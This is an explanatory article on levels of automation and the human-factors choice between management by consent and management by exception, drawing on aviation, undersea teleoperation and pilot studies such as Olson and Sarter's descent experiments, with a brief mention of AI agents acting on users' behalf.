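# Levels of Automation, Management by Consent and Management by Exception

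## The ten levels of automation and where approval and veto fall

Levels of automation are ordered scales that describe how much of a task, and how much authority over it, people give to a machine. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, developed them from 1978 onwards for remote-controlled vehicles, aircraft and process plants. Two designs near the middle of the best-known scale let a machine choose an action while a person remains responsible for the result. In management by consent, the machine acts only after a person approves its proposal. In management by exception, the machine acts unless a person stops or overrides it. For example, a cockpit computer works by consent if it displays a new route and waits for a button press. It works by exception if it announces the route and flies it a minute later unless the crew cancels.

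The choice between management by consent and management by exception now also arises for AI systems that edit files, run commands or send messages on a user's behalf. According to *Human control of AI systems*, a paper on supervising artificial agents, the 1978 scale still shapes how organisations judge how advanced these systems are.

### Supervisory control

Both designs assume supervisory control, in which a person directs and monitors a machine that does the work. For example, a mechanical arm on an unmanned submersible might have to unscrew a nut from a bolt. Under direct remote control, an operator on the ship steers every twist of the arm while watching a poor picture of murky water. Under supervisory control, the operator gives the arm a short program to grip the nut, turn it half a revolution, pull gently, and, if the nut still resists, let go and repeat. The operator then starts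 the program, watches, and stops the arm if the grip slips.

*Human control of AI systems* divides the supervisor's job into five steps: planning the task, teaching the plan to the computer, monitoring the automatic action, intervening, and learning from the experience. Intervening includes taking back control when the machine has reached its goal and interrupting it in an emergency. A similar list from HFES, the professional society for human factors, adds diagnosis between monitoring and intervention. Diagnosis matters for any design that relies on a person to stop the machine, because a stop button is useful only after the person has noticed that something is wrong and worked out what it is.

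Supervisory control is an odd job. The US National Research Council observed in *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) that automation had created more and more posts with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

### The scale of 1978

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles, especially their arms and sensors, for jobs such as searching the seabed and recovering objects. A teleoperator is a machine that extends a person's reach to a distant or dangerous place. Sheridan later wrote in his textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the scale was meant to counter the popular notion at the time that a system was either automated or not.

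Under water, the all-or-nothing view left engineers with two poor options. Manual control of every movement was tedious and prone to error, and a fully autonomous robot was not yet possible. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) recounts that Sheridan and Verplank held that neither the devices nor the understanding to build them existed yet. Intermediate levels offered some of the benefit of autonomy without requiring all of it. Sheridan and Verplank wrote that as computers took over some functions, the demands on the remaining human functions would grow, and so would the need for better interaction between people and computers.

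The report also distinguished shared control, in which person and computer work on the same task at the same time, from traded control, in which they work on it at different times. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) applies this distinction to cars. A steering wheel that applies a guiding force while the driver steers shares control with the driver. Adaptive cruise control trades it, because the system adjusts the speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front while the driver supervises. Management by consent and management by exception are mostly rules for trading control, since they settle whether the person must approve an action, or merely not veto it, before the machine may go ahead.

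Few people now see the original table. Johnson and colleagues report that it ran to three pages and that its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". One column listed the human's functions and another the computer's, with arrows showing which function triggered which. The functions were requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the human about it. Because the table described one step at a time, a whole aircraft has no single level. It can wait for approval to change its route and adjust the fuel flow to its engines without telling anyone.

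The version now in general use is a list of ten short lines that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000 as levels of "decision and action selection". MITRE, an American research organisation, keeps that title in its reprint for aviation. Most of the wording is older. *Flight to the Future*, a 1997 National Research Council report on air traffic control, prints nearly the same ten lines and credits them to a 1987 publication by Sheridan.

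The condensed list of 2000 differs from the 1978 table in at least two places. At its lowest level, the computer gives no help. In the 1978 table, as *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes it, the human at the lowest levels did everything until the computer took over to carry out the decision. At level 6, the 1978 computer "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it", whereas the 2000 computer allows "a restricted time to veto". Only the 1978 wording requires the delay to be long enough for the person to act.

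### One change of route at ten levels

Suppose an airliner is three hours from its destination and the wind ahead is stronger than forecast. A route farther north would save ten minutes. Air traffic control has cleared the aircraft for either route, so the decision is left to the crew and the flight computer.

| Level, in the wording of 2000 | What the computer does | What the crew does | If the crew does nothing |
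|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computer "offers no assistance" | Leaves the search for a route to the crew | Notices the wind, works out a better route, enters it | The aircraft stays on the old route |
| 2. Offers "a complete set" of alternatives | Lists every available route | Compares them, chooses one, enters it | Old route |
| 3. "Narrows the selection down to a few" | Lists the three fastest | Chooses among the three, enters one | Old route |
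| 4. "Suggests one alternative" | Displays the northern route | Enters it, or ignores it | Old route |
| 5. "Executes that suggestion if the human approves" | Displays the northern route with an approve button, and loads it after a press | Approves or declines | Old route |
| 6. Allows "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | Announces the northern route, counts down 60 seconds, loads it | Watches the announcement and cancels if it objects | New route after 60 seconds |
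| 7. "Executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human" | Loads the northern route, then displays a message | Reads the message | New route at once |
| 8. "Informs the human only if asked" | Loads the route and answers a query about it | Has to think of asking | New route, perhaps without the crew's knowledge |
| 9. Informs the human only if the computer "decides to" | Loads the route and reports it only if its program rates the change as worth a message | Reads whatever arrives | New route, perhaps without the crew's knowledge |
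| 10. "Decides everything", "ignoring the human" | Loads the route and accepts no input on it | Has no part in the decision | New route |

From level 2 to level 4, the computer does more of the search for options but carries out none of them. At level 5 the crew still decides, but the computer carries out the decision. A pilot who likes the suggestion at level 4 has to key it in, while at level 5 one press loads it. From level 7 upwards, the computer's part in the action hardly changes, and the levels differ mainly in what the crew finds out.

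A higher level on the scale is not necessarily better. The National Research Council's 1997 report points out that most people would want an alarm clock or a washing machine at level 7 or above, and a baby-sitting robot at level 2 or 1, if they wanted one at all. The level need not be fixed in an aircraft, since the pilot picks whichever suits the manoeuvre.

### What silence does

Level 5 is management by consent. The computer finds, chooses and prepares the route, but the aircraft does not turn until a person presses the button. Level 6 is the simplest form of management by exception. The computer needs no permission, but a person can veto an action during the veto window, the limited time between its announcement and its execution. Charles Billings, who wrote on automation in airliners, later included both designs in his own scale for the cockpit.

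The two levels can look almost identical on a screen, with the same route, the same map and a button to press. But if nobody presses the button, the system carries out the action under management by exception and not under management by consent.

A crew may not respond to a proposed northern route because it has studied the route and likes it, because it is busy with a sick passenger, or because nobody saw the message. A machine that waits for approval does not need to tell these cases apart, since it stays on the old route in all of them. A machine that works by exception turns north unless the crew objects, even if nobody saw the message.

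Blocking an action can also be dangerous. Suppose the computer proposes the new route because of a thunderstorm instead of a headwind. If the crew is inattentive, an aircraft with a level 5 computer flies into the storm with the new route still on the display, while one with a level 6 computer flies around it. Without an attentive supervisor, management by consent guards against wrong actions but can hold up good ones. Management by exception avoids that delay but lets wrong actions through.

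*Plan or not* (2014) includes both rules about silence in a single experiment. People worked with a remote robot in a simulated search-and-rescue task and saw only its camera feed. Each time the robot finished an action, it beeped and gave the person 10 seconds to choose the next one from a list. One version of the robot could plan. It highlighted the action it had picked and carried it out if the person did not respond in time, which is level 6. The other version, which could not plan, offered the list and kept waiting if the person did not respond. This is closer to level 2 than to level 5, because the robot proposed no action for the person to approve. The versions differed in planning as well as in how they handled silence, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the silence rule. They do show why the two rules suit different robots, since a robot can proceed on silence only if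 it has already chosen an action.

How long a veto window should be depends on what the person has to do in it. An article on SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, discusses whether air traffic controllers whom automation alerted only when two aircraft might collide would have time to drop an unrelated task, look at the situation and understand it. A controller already watching the two aircraft may need a few seconds. One who has been on the telephone has to start from nothing, so a window that suits the first controller is too short for the second. Johnson and colleagues note that Sheridan and Verplank's "plenty of time" assumed a person who follows the computer's activity as it happens. Oddly, the 1978 list of functions included approving an action but not stopping one, although level 6 depends on the person being able to stop an action.

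The veto depends on vigilance, which is sustained attention to rare signals and tends to decline over a watch. Approval also requires attention, but a machine that works by consent waits for an answer, so a lapse causes a noticeable delay. If a lapse outlasts the veto window, the machine goes ahead, and there may be no sign that the operator wasn't paying attention.

### Acting first and reporting afterwards

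Level 7 is harder to classify. The computer loads the northern route, the aircraft begins its turn, and a message appears. Whether this is management by exception depends on what the crew can do after reading the message, which the ten-level list does not specify.

If a pilot can bring back the old route with one command, the crew still manages by exception, but it now vetoes the change after it has started instead of before. As at level 6, the new route stands unless somebody objects. At level 6 the crew can cancel during the veto window before the aircraft changes course, while at level 7 each minute of inattention takes the aircraft farther along a route that it may have to leave again. If the crew cannot bring back the old route, the message only informs them. The National Research Council read level 7 in this stricter way in 1997, as automation that carries out a function and tells the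 operator about it while the operator "cannot influence the decision". Such a report gives the crew no control over the route, but they can still use it to warn the destination of a new arrival time or prepare for different weather.

An override must also be able to prevent or reverse the action's effects. A crew can undo a route change with some loss of fuel and time, but it cannot recover fuel it has dumped, so an option to cancel is useless once the tanks are empty. When an action cannot be reversed, or interrupted before it does harm, management by exception gives a person a say only if it allows time for a veto before the system acts.

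A crew's power to override the same automated function varies from one aircraft to another. Flight envelope protection is software that keeps an aircraft within the speeds and angles at which it can fly safely. The National Research Council reported that an Airbus A320 crew could override it only by switching off certain flight control computers. The MD-11 and the Boeing 777 had "soft" limits that a crew could push through. The protection acts without the crew's approval on all three aircraft, so a label such as "level 7" would not show how easily a pilot who disagreed with the computer could override it.

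There are good reasons to let a machine act without asking. De Winter and colleagues cite advanced emergency braking in cars, which switches itself on and can override the driver when time is critical. Waiting for approval or a veto would use up the distance the car needs to stop.

At levels 8 and 9 the crew may still have the authority to restore the old route, so the design is formally still management by exception. But they can use that authority only if they learn that the route has changed. At level 8 someone has to suspect a change and ask. At level 9 a pilot might first learn of it from an unfamiliar coastline. At level 10 the crew cannot reverse the change even if they know about it.

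## Later scales and the dispute over their use

The ten levels in the 2000 scale describe how a person and a machine share the choice of an action. Before that choice, one of them has to notice the stronger wind and work out how many minutes of delay it will cause. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) included this earlier work by dividing a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

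### Four functions in one system

The collision avoidance system on airliners, TCAS, automates some functions more than others. It acquires information by sending radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, and analyses the replies to work out how soon each aircraft will come closest. Both functions are close to fully automatic. When a collision threatens, the system chooses one manoeuvre, such as a climb, and announces it. This choice is at about level 4 (the computer suggests one alternative). Execution is manual on most airliners, where a pilot flies the manoeuvre.

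Airbus later offered an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre itself. The mode automates the execution and also raises the automation of the choice from level 4 to about level 7, because the aircraft no longer waits for the crew to accept the computer's choice. If the crew does nothing, an aircraft with the mode climbs instead of staying on its collision course. Choosing and carrying out are hard to separate on the ten-line list because its lines describe both from level 5 upwards.

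Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers choose the levels of automation, since automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. Their primary criteria are the effects on the person, including mental workload, loss of skill, situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next) and complacency (checking automation too little because it has been reliable so far). Secondary criteria include the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

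For the Airbus mode, a designer would ask whether pilots who no longer fly the climb could still recognise a bad one and take over, then how often the computer chooses badly and what a bad climb could cause. The answers may conflict, because a crew has only seconds to act, which favours the autopilot, but flying the manoeuvre by hand keeps the pilots in practice. The method is qualitative, so two designers could agree on all these effects and still choose different levels.

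### The taxonomy of 1999

Mica Endsley and David Kaber had divided the task in a similar way a year earlier, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They hoped that intermediate levels would keep operators involved and so reduce the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person who has been watching a task instead of doing it takes over slowly or poorly. Their four functions are monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. The person, the computer or both perform each function.

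| Level | Monitors | Generates options | Selects | Carries out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
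| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

At levels 5 and 7 of the taxonomy, the person selects an option and the computer carries it out. At level 5 a crew can add its own route to the computer's suggestions, while at level 7 it can pick only from the computer's routes. The 1978 list covers whether the computer supplies options, but not whether the person may add to them. Endsley and Kaber also included monitoring, which the 1978 functions left out, and allowed a person and a computer to share a function. But they had no column for what the computer tells the person, which is the main difference between the upper levels of the 1978 list.

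Level 6 of the taxonomy includes management by consent. The computer can select an option and carry it out if the person agrees, but the person may choose a different one. Level 9 is management by exception, because the computer acts and the person steps in if necessary. Endsley and Kaber called level 9 supervisory control, using the term more narrowly than Sheridan did. Their taxonomy has no separate level for machines that give the person time to veto an action, so a machine that waits 60 seconds and one that acts at once would both be at level 9.

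Automation also doesn't increase steadily with level in every column. Between levels 6 and 7, the person stops helping to generate options but regains sole charge of selecting one, so which level is more automated depends on which function matters more.

### One label for many functions

The US armed services used levels for a purpose their inventors had not planned, drawing up roadmaps for unmanned vehicles in which each higher level of "autonomy" was a milestone. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, told the department to abandon levels altogether.

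One of their objections was that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and each can have its own division of work. A drone might hold its course without help while an operator points the camera and a commander decides whether to extend the flight. The drone is then at several levels at once, and the division of work can change between take-off, search and landing. A plan to move the whole vehicle from level 4 to level 5 does not specify which function engineers should change.

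The Defense Science Board also argued that levels draw attention to the computer and away from the people working with it, so programmes built sophisticated functions but neglected the displays and tools operators needed to check that a vehicle was doing what they wanted. Extra staff then had to fill the gaps. This was a panel's judgement after reviewing programmes and research, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of programmes with and without levels would be. The panel also attributed trouble to the military rushing many systems into combat without enough training or support.

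The panel proposed that designers examine a system in three ways instead of assigning it a number. They would ask which people each function serves, from the operator of one vehicle up to the mission commander, and how the division of work changes over a mission. They would also state the trade-offs they were accepting, such as using a route planner that gives precise results in familiar conditions but copes badly with surprises.

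The panel held that Sheridan's 1978 scale was a vocabulary for describing an interaction at a given moment, and that others had misread it as a set of levels for whole vehicles. Sheridan defended the scale similarly in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, answering the complaint that it gave no guidance on system design by pointing out that the original paper was never meant to provide any. This is a fair defence of the 1978 list, but it does not cover the model of 2000, which he co-authored and which offered "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far.

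The dispute among researchers reached its height in 2018, when the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on models of human–automation interaction. Some of its papers had appeared online in 2017. Kaber opened the issue with an article on the problems of levels, and other specialists replied. EE World, an engineering news outlet, reported that he listed several conceptual criticisms, including that levels do not specify who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question.

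TCAS illustrates the point about responsibility. It is classed at a level where the system only suggests an action, such as a climb. But international rules require pilots to follow the announced manoeuvre, even against an air traffic controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A pilot who ignored the manoeuvre would therefore have much more to explain than one who ignored a suggested route.

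Miller (2017) objected to dividing a continuous range of relationships into discrete blocks and then treating everything within a block as the same. His counterexample was an e-mail filter. Suppose a filter deletes messages from known fraudsters without telling the user, moves probable advertising to a junk folder, and leaves doubtful messages in the inbox with a button that offers to remove them. Assigning the filter a single level would hide the difference between acting without notice in the first case and asking for approval in the last. The four-function model does not help much either, because all three rules belong to the same function, choosing what to do with a message.

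According to Kaber's *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), Miller granted that discrete levels can reveal some causal links between features of automation and human performance. However, the levels leave out details that a designer needs.

Endsley's reply in the special issue, as Kaber summarises it, was that levels are useful but designers need a model covering more factors. Her own model of how people oversee autonomous systems, set out earlier in *From Here to Autonomy*, includes the level as one variable alongside the interface and the way people and automation interact. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley chooses the level separately for functions such as guidance and targeting, and allows the level for a task to change over time. This answers the Defense Science Board's objection about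 whole vehicles but does not fully answer Miller's, because the e-mail filter treats different messages differently within one function and at the same moment.

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying his model in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns. The model combines functions and levels into a "degree of automation", which is higher when automation extends to a later function, such as choosing instead of analysing, or does more within a function. A designer can use it to rank systems with different profiles. The ranking is clear if one system automates everything that another does and also carries out the action. It is less clear if one system analyses information thoroughly and leaves the choice to the person, while the other analyses little but suggests an action, because the designer must judge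 how much each function counts.

### Interdependence

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues question what levels measure. A level describes who does each piece of work. They argue that designers should instead start from interdependence, the ways a person and a machine rely on each other as they work.

Two underwater arms might both run an operator's program for removing a nut, which puts them at the same level of automation. One might display how hard it is gripping, indicate that it will let go if the nut resists, and accept a correction halfway through the turn, while the other shows only a green light until it has finished or failed. The operator can help the first arm through a difficulty but can only stop the second. An arm that can do more by itself may need better communication with its operator, because more can happen between one instruction and the next.

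Their method, coactive design, breaks a job into steps. For each step, designers ask who could do it alone, who could do it with help, and who could give that help. They then work out what each party must be able to see, predict and direct to make that help possible. Kaber recommends the method for detailed design and for tests with prototypes. Van Tuijn and colleagues describe a later approach, team design patterns, which uses diagrams to record the roles, responsibilities and coordination of people and machines.

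Endsley's oversight model covers part of this because it includes the interface. Wickens's degree of automation would not distinguish the two arms, because they automate the same functions to the same extent. The critics of levels also disagree with one another. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejects the idea that computers are teammates or partners and wants them to support people's activities. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, their reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning warned that researchers who focused on teamwork or trust alone could narrow a designer's view as much as levels had.

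### Whether levels can guide a design

Jamieson and Skraaning, who had spent years on realistic simulator studies of process control, thought the concept itself was the problem and that more detailed levels would not fix it. Kaber wanted more detailed levels, with a description of how people respond at each one. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that this would require large amounts of data on human performance that researchers did not have and were unlikely to get. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments supports Wickens's claim that a higher degree of automation helps in routine work but makes failures harder to handle, though Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the claim holds in settings as complex as a nuclear control room.

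They also reported two cases in which practitioners had tried levels and given them up. A working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had begun with a simple hierarchy of explicit levels. But pilots could switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system separately and in various combinations, which did not form a single order. The airlines revised their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

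The other case comes from oil drilling. At a workshop in 2014, Clinton Chapman of the oilfield company Schlumberger said that a technical group had been reviewing levels of automation over its previous five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone in the audience found them useful, and nobody said they did. Jamieson, who was there, stood up to check that he had understood correctly. One audience's response is weak evidence about a whole industry, and the airlines' experience is stronger evidence because it came from training and daily flying.

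Kaber could cite the scale published by SAE International, an engineering standards body, as a success. It grades driving automation in six levels, from 0 to 5, and has become the usual vocabulary for automated cars. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance, although both intervene in controlling the car's speed or direction. The scale's wide use shows that manufacturers and regulators find its vocabulary convenient, but it is weaker evidence that the levels help engineers design cars.

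Kaber also argued that designers should keep levels until they have something better. The two critics thought this was a poor reason to keep a theory that predicts badly. They added that levels had not helped them with practical questions about highly automated nuclear plants, such as whether a crew should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that coordinates the rest, and whether one operator or the whole crew should talk to the automation.

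Sheridan doubted that anyone would find a full replacement. EE World quoted him as saying that a science of dividing functions between people and machines may be unachievable, and that the design of large systems would continue to depend mostly on experience, art and trial and error. He thus concedes much of the critics' case about levels, but his argument also casts doubt on more ambitious methods, including theirs.

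By 2019 Kaber had settled on a compromise, recommending the 1999 taxonomy for identifying feasible divisions of work at the concept stage and other methods for later working out the details and testing. The two sides disagree less on this point than their language suggests, since Jamieson and Skraaning had also written that the abstraction may not hold up beyond conceptual design.

### High automation with high human control

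Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objected to placing human control and full automation at opposite ends of a single scale. He argued that this leads designers to believe that more automation must mean less human control. He proposed two separate dimensions instead, human control and computer automation, each of which can be low or high.

An airbag is high on automation and low on human control, because nobody has time to intervene. Playing the piano is the reverse, and a mousetrap is low on both. A surgical robot that lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs can be high on both. Shneiderman recommended that combination for complex and poorly understood tasks. He also wanted limits on human control, and cited the interlock that prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing gear gauge registers that the aircraft is on the ground.

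The surgical robot combines automation and control because they apply to different parts of the job. The surgeon decides where to cut, and the machine makes the movement finer. The four-function model already allows for this, with a manual choice and automated execution. Shneiderman knew the model but thought it still implied that full automation is the goal. His reading describes the military roadmaps well but is hard to reconcile with the model's criteria, which can favour a lower level. Sheridan said in 2000 that he was surprised people had taken the published levels so seriously.

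However, some of the trade-off still applies to any single decision. Better displays and a longer veto window give a crew more influence over a computer that acts without approval, but the crew must still veto an action to stop it.

### Approval and veto for a single decision

Many objections to levels of automation do not apply to management by consent and management by exception, because each rule specifies only whether the system takes a particular action when the operator does not respond. A designer can use either rule without assigning a level to the whole system or treating veto as the next level after approval. But the designer has to state which decision the rule governs, because an airliner that waits for approval of a new route may fly a collision avoidance climb without approval.

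Two decisions made under the same rule can differ in how much the person knows. A crew may have full authority to approve the computer's proposed route while the computer also selects which winds and storms appear on the display. If it leaves out a storm, the proposal and the crew's approval rest on the same mistake. A four-function profile would show that dependence, but the label "management by consent" does not.

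Under management by exception, the person usually does nothing, so a list of who does what makes the person look unimportant. Kaber reports that Neelam Naikar, in the special issue, wanted designers to consider who can do what as well. For a veto, that means asking whether the person can notice the announcement, understand it and stop the action in time. Johnson and Bradshaw's question about what each party must be able to see, predict and direct leads to the same checks.

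Whether a pilot manages by consent or by exception also depends on the size of the decision. A pilot who approves a route with twelve turns consents once, and the aircraft then makes each turn without further approval unless the pilot intervenes. The pilot is therefore managing the route by consent and the individual turns by exception. A designer could instead require approval at every turn, which would let the pilot refuse any of them but would mean twelve interruptions.

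## Management by consent in the cockpit

In a 1991 NASA memorandum, Charles Billings defined management by consent as an arrangement in which the automation works on its own once it has its goals, but needs its manager's consent before it starts each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. A crew would approve the start of a descent, for example, but not every change of speed on the way down.

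His scale, a "control-management continuum", runs from flying by hand to autonomous operation, in which the pilot has almost nothing to do. Management by delegation is just below management by consent. The pilot gives the autopilot a heading, an altitude or a path, and it follows that instruction until it receives another. Management by exception is just above management by consent. As with the 1978 scale, a whole aircraft can't be placed at a single level, because a pilot might set the thrust by hand while the autopilot steers.

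Management by consent and management by exception overlap in Billings's table of roles, where a pilot who manages by exception must still consent to critical decisions. The two differ mainly in more routine work. Under consent, the pilot also approves changes in the aircraft's state, the running of checklists and the handling of faults, and carries out critical actions by hand.

### The Airbus descent and the case for consent

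Billings's example was the Airbus A320. Its flight management computer, which guides the aircraft along the planned route, can work out the best point to start descending from cruising altitude, but the aircraft stays level until a pilot enables the programmed descent. Billings knew of no earlier aircraft automation that worked by consent. A missed approval has fairly minor consequences in this case, because an aircraft that starts down late is too high and has to descend faster or fly farther before it can land.

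He added that, taken to its logical conclusion, the principle meant that even the yaw damper in older airliners worked by consent, because pilots could switch it off. A yaw damper automatically counters the side-to-side swinging of the nose. Calling it an example of consent stretches the term too far, because a damper that runs until somebody disables it works by exception.

Billings favoured management by consent because he worried about how automation affected pilots on long flights. The flight management systems of the time could fly an entire trip from instructions the crew had entered beforehand, which left pilots crossing an ocean with very little to do for hours. He wrote that even capable and motivated pilots get tired, lose concentration or worry about private problems. If they had to enable each phase of the flight, they would know what the aircraft was about to do and could object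 if the timing was wrong.

He also expected future computers to advise on decisions or make them, and thought crews would need to watch such systems closely for a long time before relying on them. Requiring consent would limit a new system's influence during that period.

Adding button presses is not enough to keep pilots involved. Billings warned that pilots resent tasks whose only purpose is to check that they are still present, and find ways around them. An approval has to matter to the flight, and the pilots have to see that it does. Enabling a descent probably meets both requirements, because a crew can have good reasons to stay high, such as rough air below. One airline suggested giving long-haul crews the tools to keep replanning the flight for the best fuel economy, which would involve them through useful work instead of confirmations.

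Billings's main reservation about his own proposal was that pilots' consent might not be informed. He called for more basic research into how to require consent without it becoming "perfunctory", meaning given out of routine. More requests for approval give a crew more occasions to think about the flight, but a crew that has approved the same step on hundreds of flights has less reason to examine it again. He offered no method for finding the right number of requests.

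Billings also considered the reverse arrangement, in which the automation requires pilots to confirm their own actions. On two occasions, pilots of a twin-engined airliner had shut off the fuel to both engines shortly after take-off because they thought they were operating the electronic engine controllers. Billings suggested that future aircraft might require confirmation of certain actions, or prevent pilots from taking them at all. Confirmation would have helped these crews only if the message had mentioned the fuel, because they were sure they had the right switches and would have answered yes to a message that read only "Confirm?"

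### What pilots preferred

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter asked 206 airline pilots to compare management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent and most often cited control as the reason.

Pilots' preference shifted towards management by exception when workload or time pressure was high, and when tasks were of low criticality. Approving an action takes attention that a busy pilot could use elsewhere, and there is little point in giving that attention to a trivial action. The effect of time pressure is less straightforward, because an urgent task may also be critical. When two aircraft are on a collision course, for example, the urgency is a reason to let the machine act, but the criticality is a reason for the pilot to keep the decision.

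Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point. The survey did not test whether these surprises made them want to approve actions, or whether approval would have prevented the surprises. It recorded pilots' preferences, and pilots can still miss errors under a design they prefer.

Many pilots also said that overriding the automation was too easy, too difficult, or both. A pilot can have both complaints because switching off an autopilot takes a moment, while reprogramming the flight computer can be a struggle. Olson (2001) writes in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that more than 75% of the override problems that pilots of computerised cockpits reported in earlier work with Sarter involved reprogramming rather than taking over by hand.

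Under management by consent, refusing a proposal often leaves the pilot with more work. A pilot who declines a new descent path has to enter a different one or fly the descent with less help from the automation. If accepting takes one press and refusing takes two minutes of typing, a pilot with a mild doubt has a strong reason to accept.

### Thirty pilots and eight descents

The pilots' preference makes sense if pilots will recognise a bad proposal when they have the chance to refuse it. Data link offered a way to test that. It lets air traffic controllers send a clearance (permission to fly a particular path, altitude or speed) as a text message instead of speaking it over the radio. The crew accepts or rejects the message. Some systems can load an accepted clearance straight into the flight computer, so nobody has to type it.

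Hahn and Hansman (1992) studied how automatic programming of the flight computer and reading clearances back to the controller affected pilots' situational awareness. In *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, they sent pilots clearances they should have refused and recorded whether the pilots noticed.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested a larger set of conflicts. They asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to a series of clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict between what the clearance or the automation would do and what the pilot should have wanted. The pilots could disallow a proposed action. Olson and Sarter also compared higher and lower time pressure and different display designs, and recorded the pilots' spoken accounts of their thinking.

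*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divided the conflicts into two groups according to the source of the problem. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong for the flight. It may contradict a rule or another constraint. For instance, airliners over the United States must normally fly no faster than 250 knots below 10,000 feet, so a clearance to fly at 280 knots at 8,000 feet would be a goal conflict. The clearance may also be impossible given the state of the aircraft, as when a controller clears a crew to "descend" to an altitude above their current one.

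In an implementation conflict, the clearance is sound, but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot did not expect or want. It may do too little, for example by loading a new route without its speed limit. It may carry out the clearance differently, for example with a much steeper descent than the pilot had in mind. Or it may do more than expected and change something the clearance did not mention.

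Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not disallow the action or step in. They missed implementation conflicts more often than goal conflicts, and were most likely to miss an implementation conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

The experiment had no group that managed the same descents by exception, so it cannot show that consent protects a crew less well than a veto would. It does show that a pilot's approval is weak evidence that the approved action is right. In one respect, the pilots' task was easier than it would be in airline service, because every descent contained a conflict. An airline crew may accept sound clearances for months, and people find rare problems harder to spot than frequent ones.

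### Time, altitude and trust

Olson explained the effect of time pressure by reviewing research on hurried decisions. People who are short of time use less information or use it more superficially, give more weight to the sources they consider most important, and tend to stick to one strategy. A hurried pilot would therefore probably read the clearance on the screen without considering its consequences.

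He illustrated this with the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew had accepted an unexpected offer of a straight-in approach, which left them little time to prepare. When the controller cleared them to fly directly to a beacon called Rozo, they entered "R", which in the computer's database belonged to a different beacon, near Bogotá. The aircraft began to turn almost all the way round while descending among mountains, and the crew needed nearly a minute to realise that it was heading the wrong way. On the 757 a route change takes effect only after a pilot presses an execute key, so the crew had consented to a course they did not understand.

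In the simulator, loading clearances automatically into the flight computer and the autopilot's control panel also made pilots less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. Olson attributed this to weaker knowledge of their own altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some of them responded late or started troubleshooting an autopilot they thought was faulty. Pilots who set an altitude by hand have to read the number and turn a knob to it, and may notice that they are turning it up, but loading with a single press removes this accidental check.

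Olson cited Hahn and Hansman's work for the idea that automation, by relieving pilots of the details of control, may also give them a better picture of the route ahead and any hazards near it. But a pilot who knows the route very well can still miss a clearance to the wrong altitude, because spotting it depends on knowing the aircraft's current altitude.

Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their current aircraft were the least likely to notice the automation's errors. Olson thought they might have forgotten parts of their initial training without yet having enough experience to compensate. If he is right, airlines should not assume that a pilot in the second year on an aircraft approves the automation's actions more carefully than a newcomer.

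The results on trust are harder to interpret. In his doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts. This is unsurprising, since someone who trusts the sender has less reason to examine the message. But pilots with low trust in the automation were also poor at detecting conflicts, although one would expect suspicious pilots to check more. Perhaps pilots who distrust the automation know it less well, and so have a poorer idea of what it should do. It would be rash to conclude that raising pilots' trust in the automation would make them better at catching its mistakes.

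### Why extra actions go unnoticed

Suppose a controller moves an arriving 757 to a parallel runway. The crew has already entered the altitude limits for the approach, such as a requirement to cross a certain point at 7,000 feet. When a pilot selects the new runway in the flight computer, the software deletes those limits, as it does on many other Boeing aircraft.

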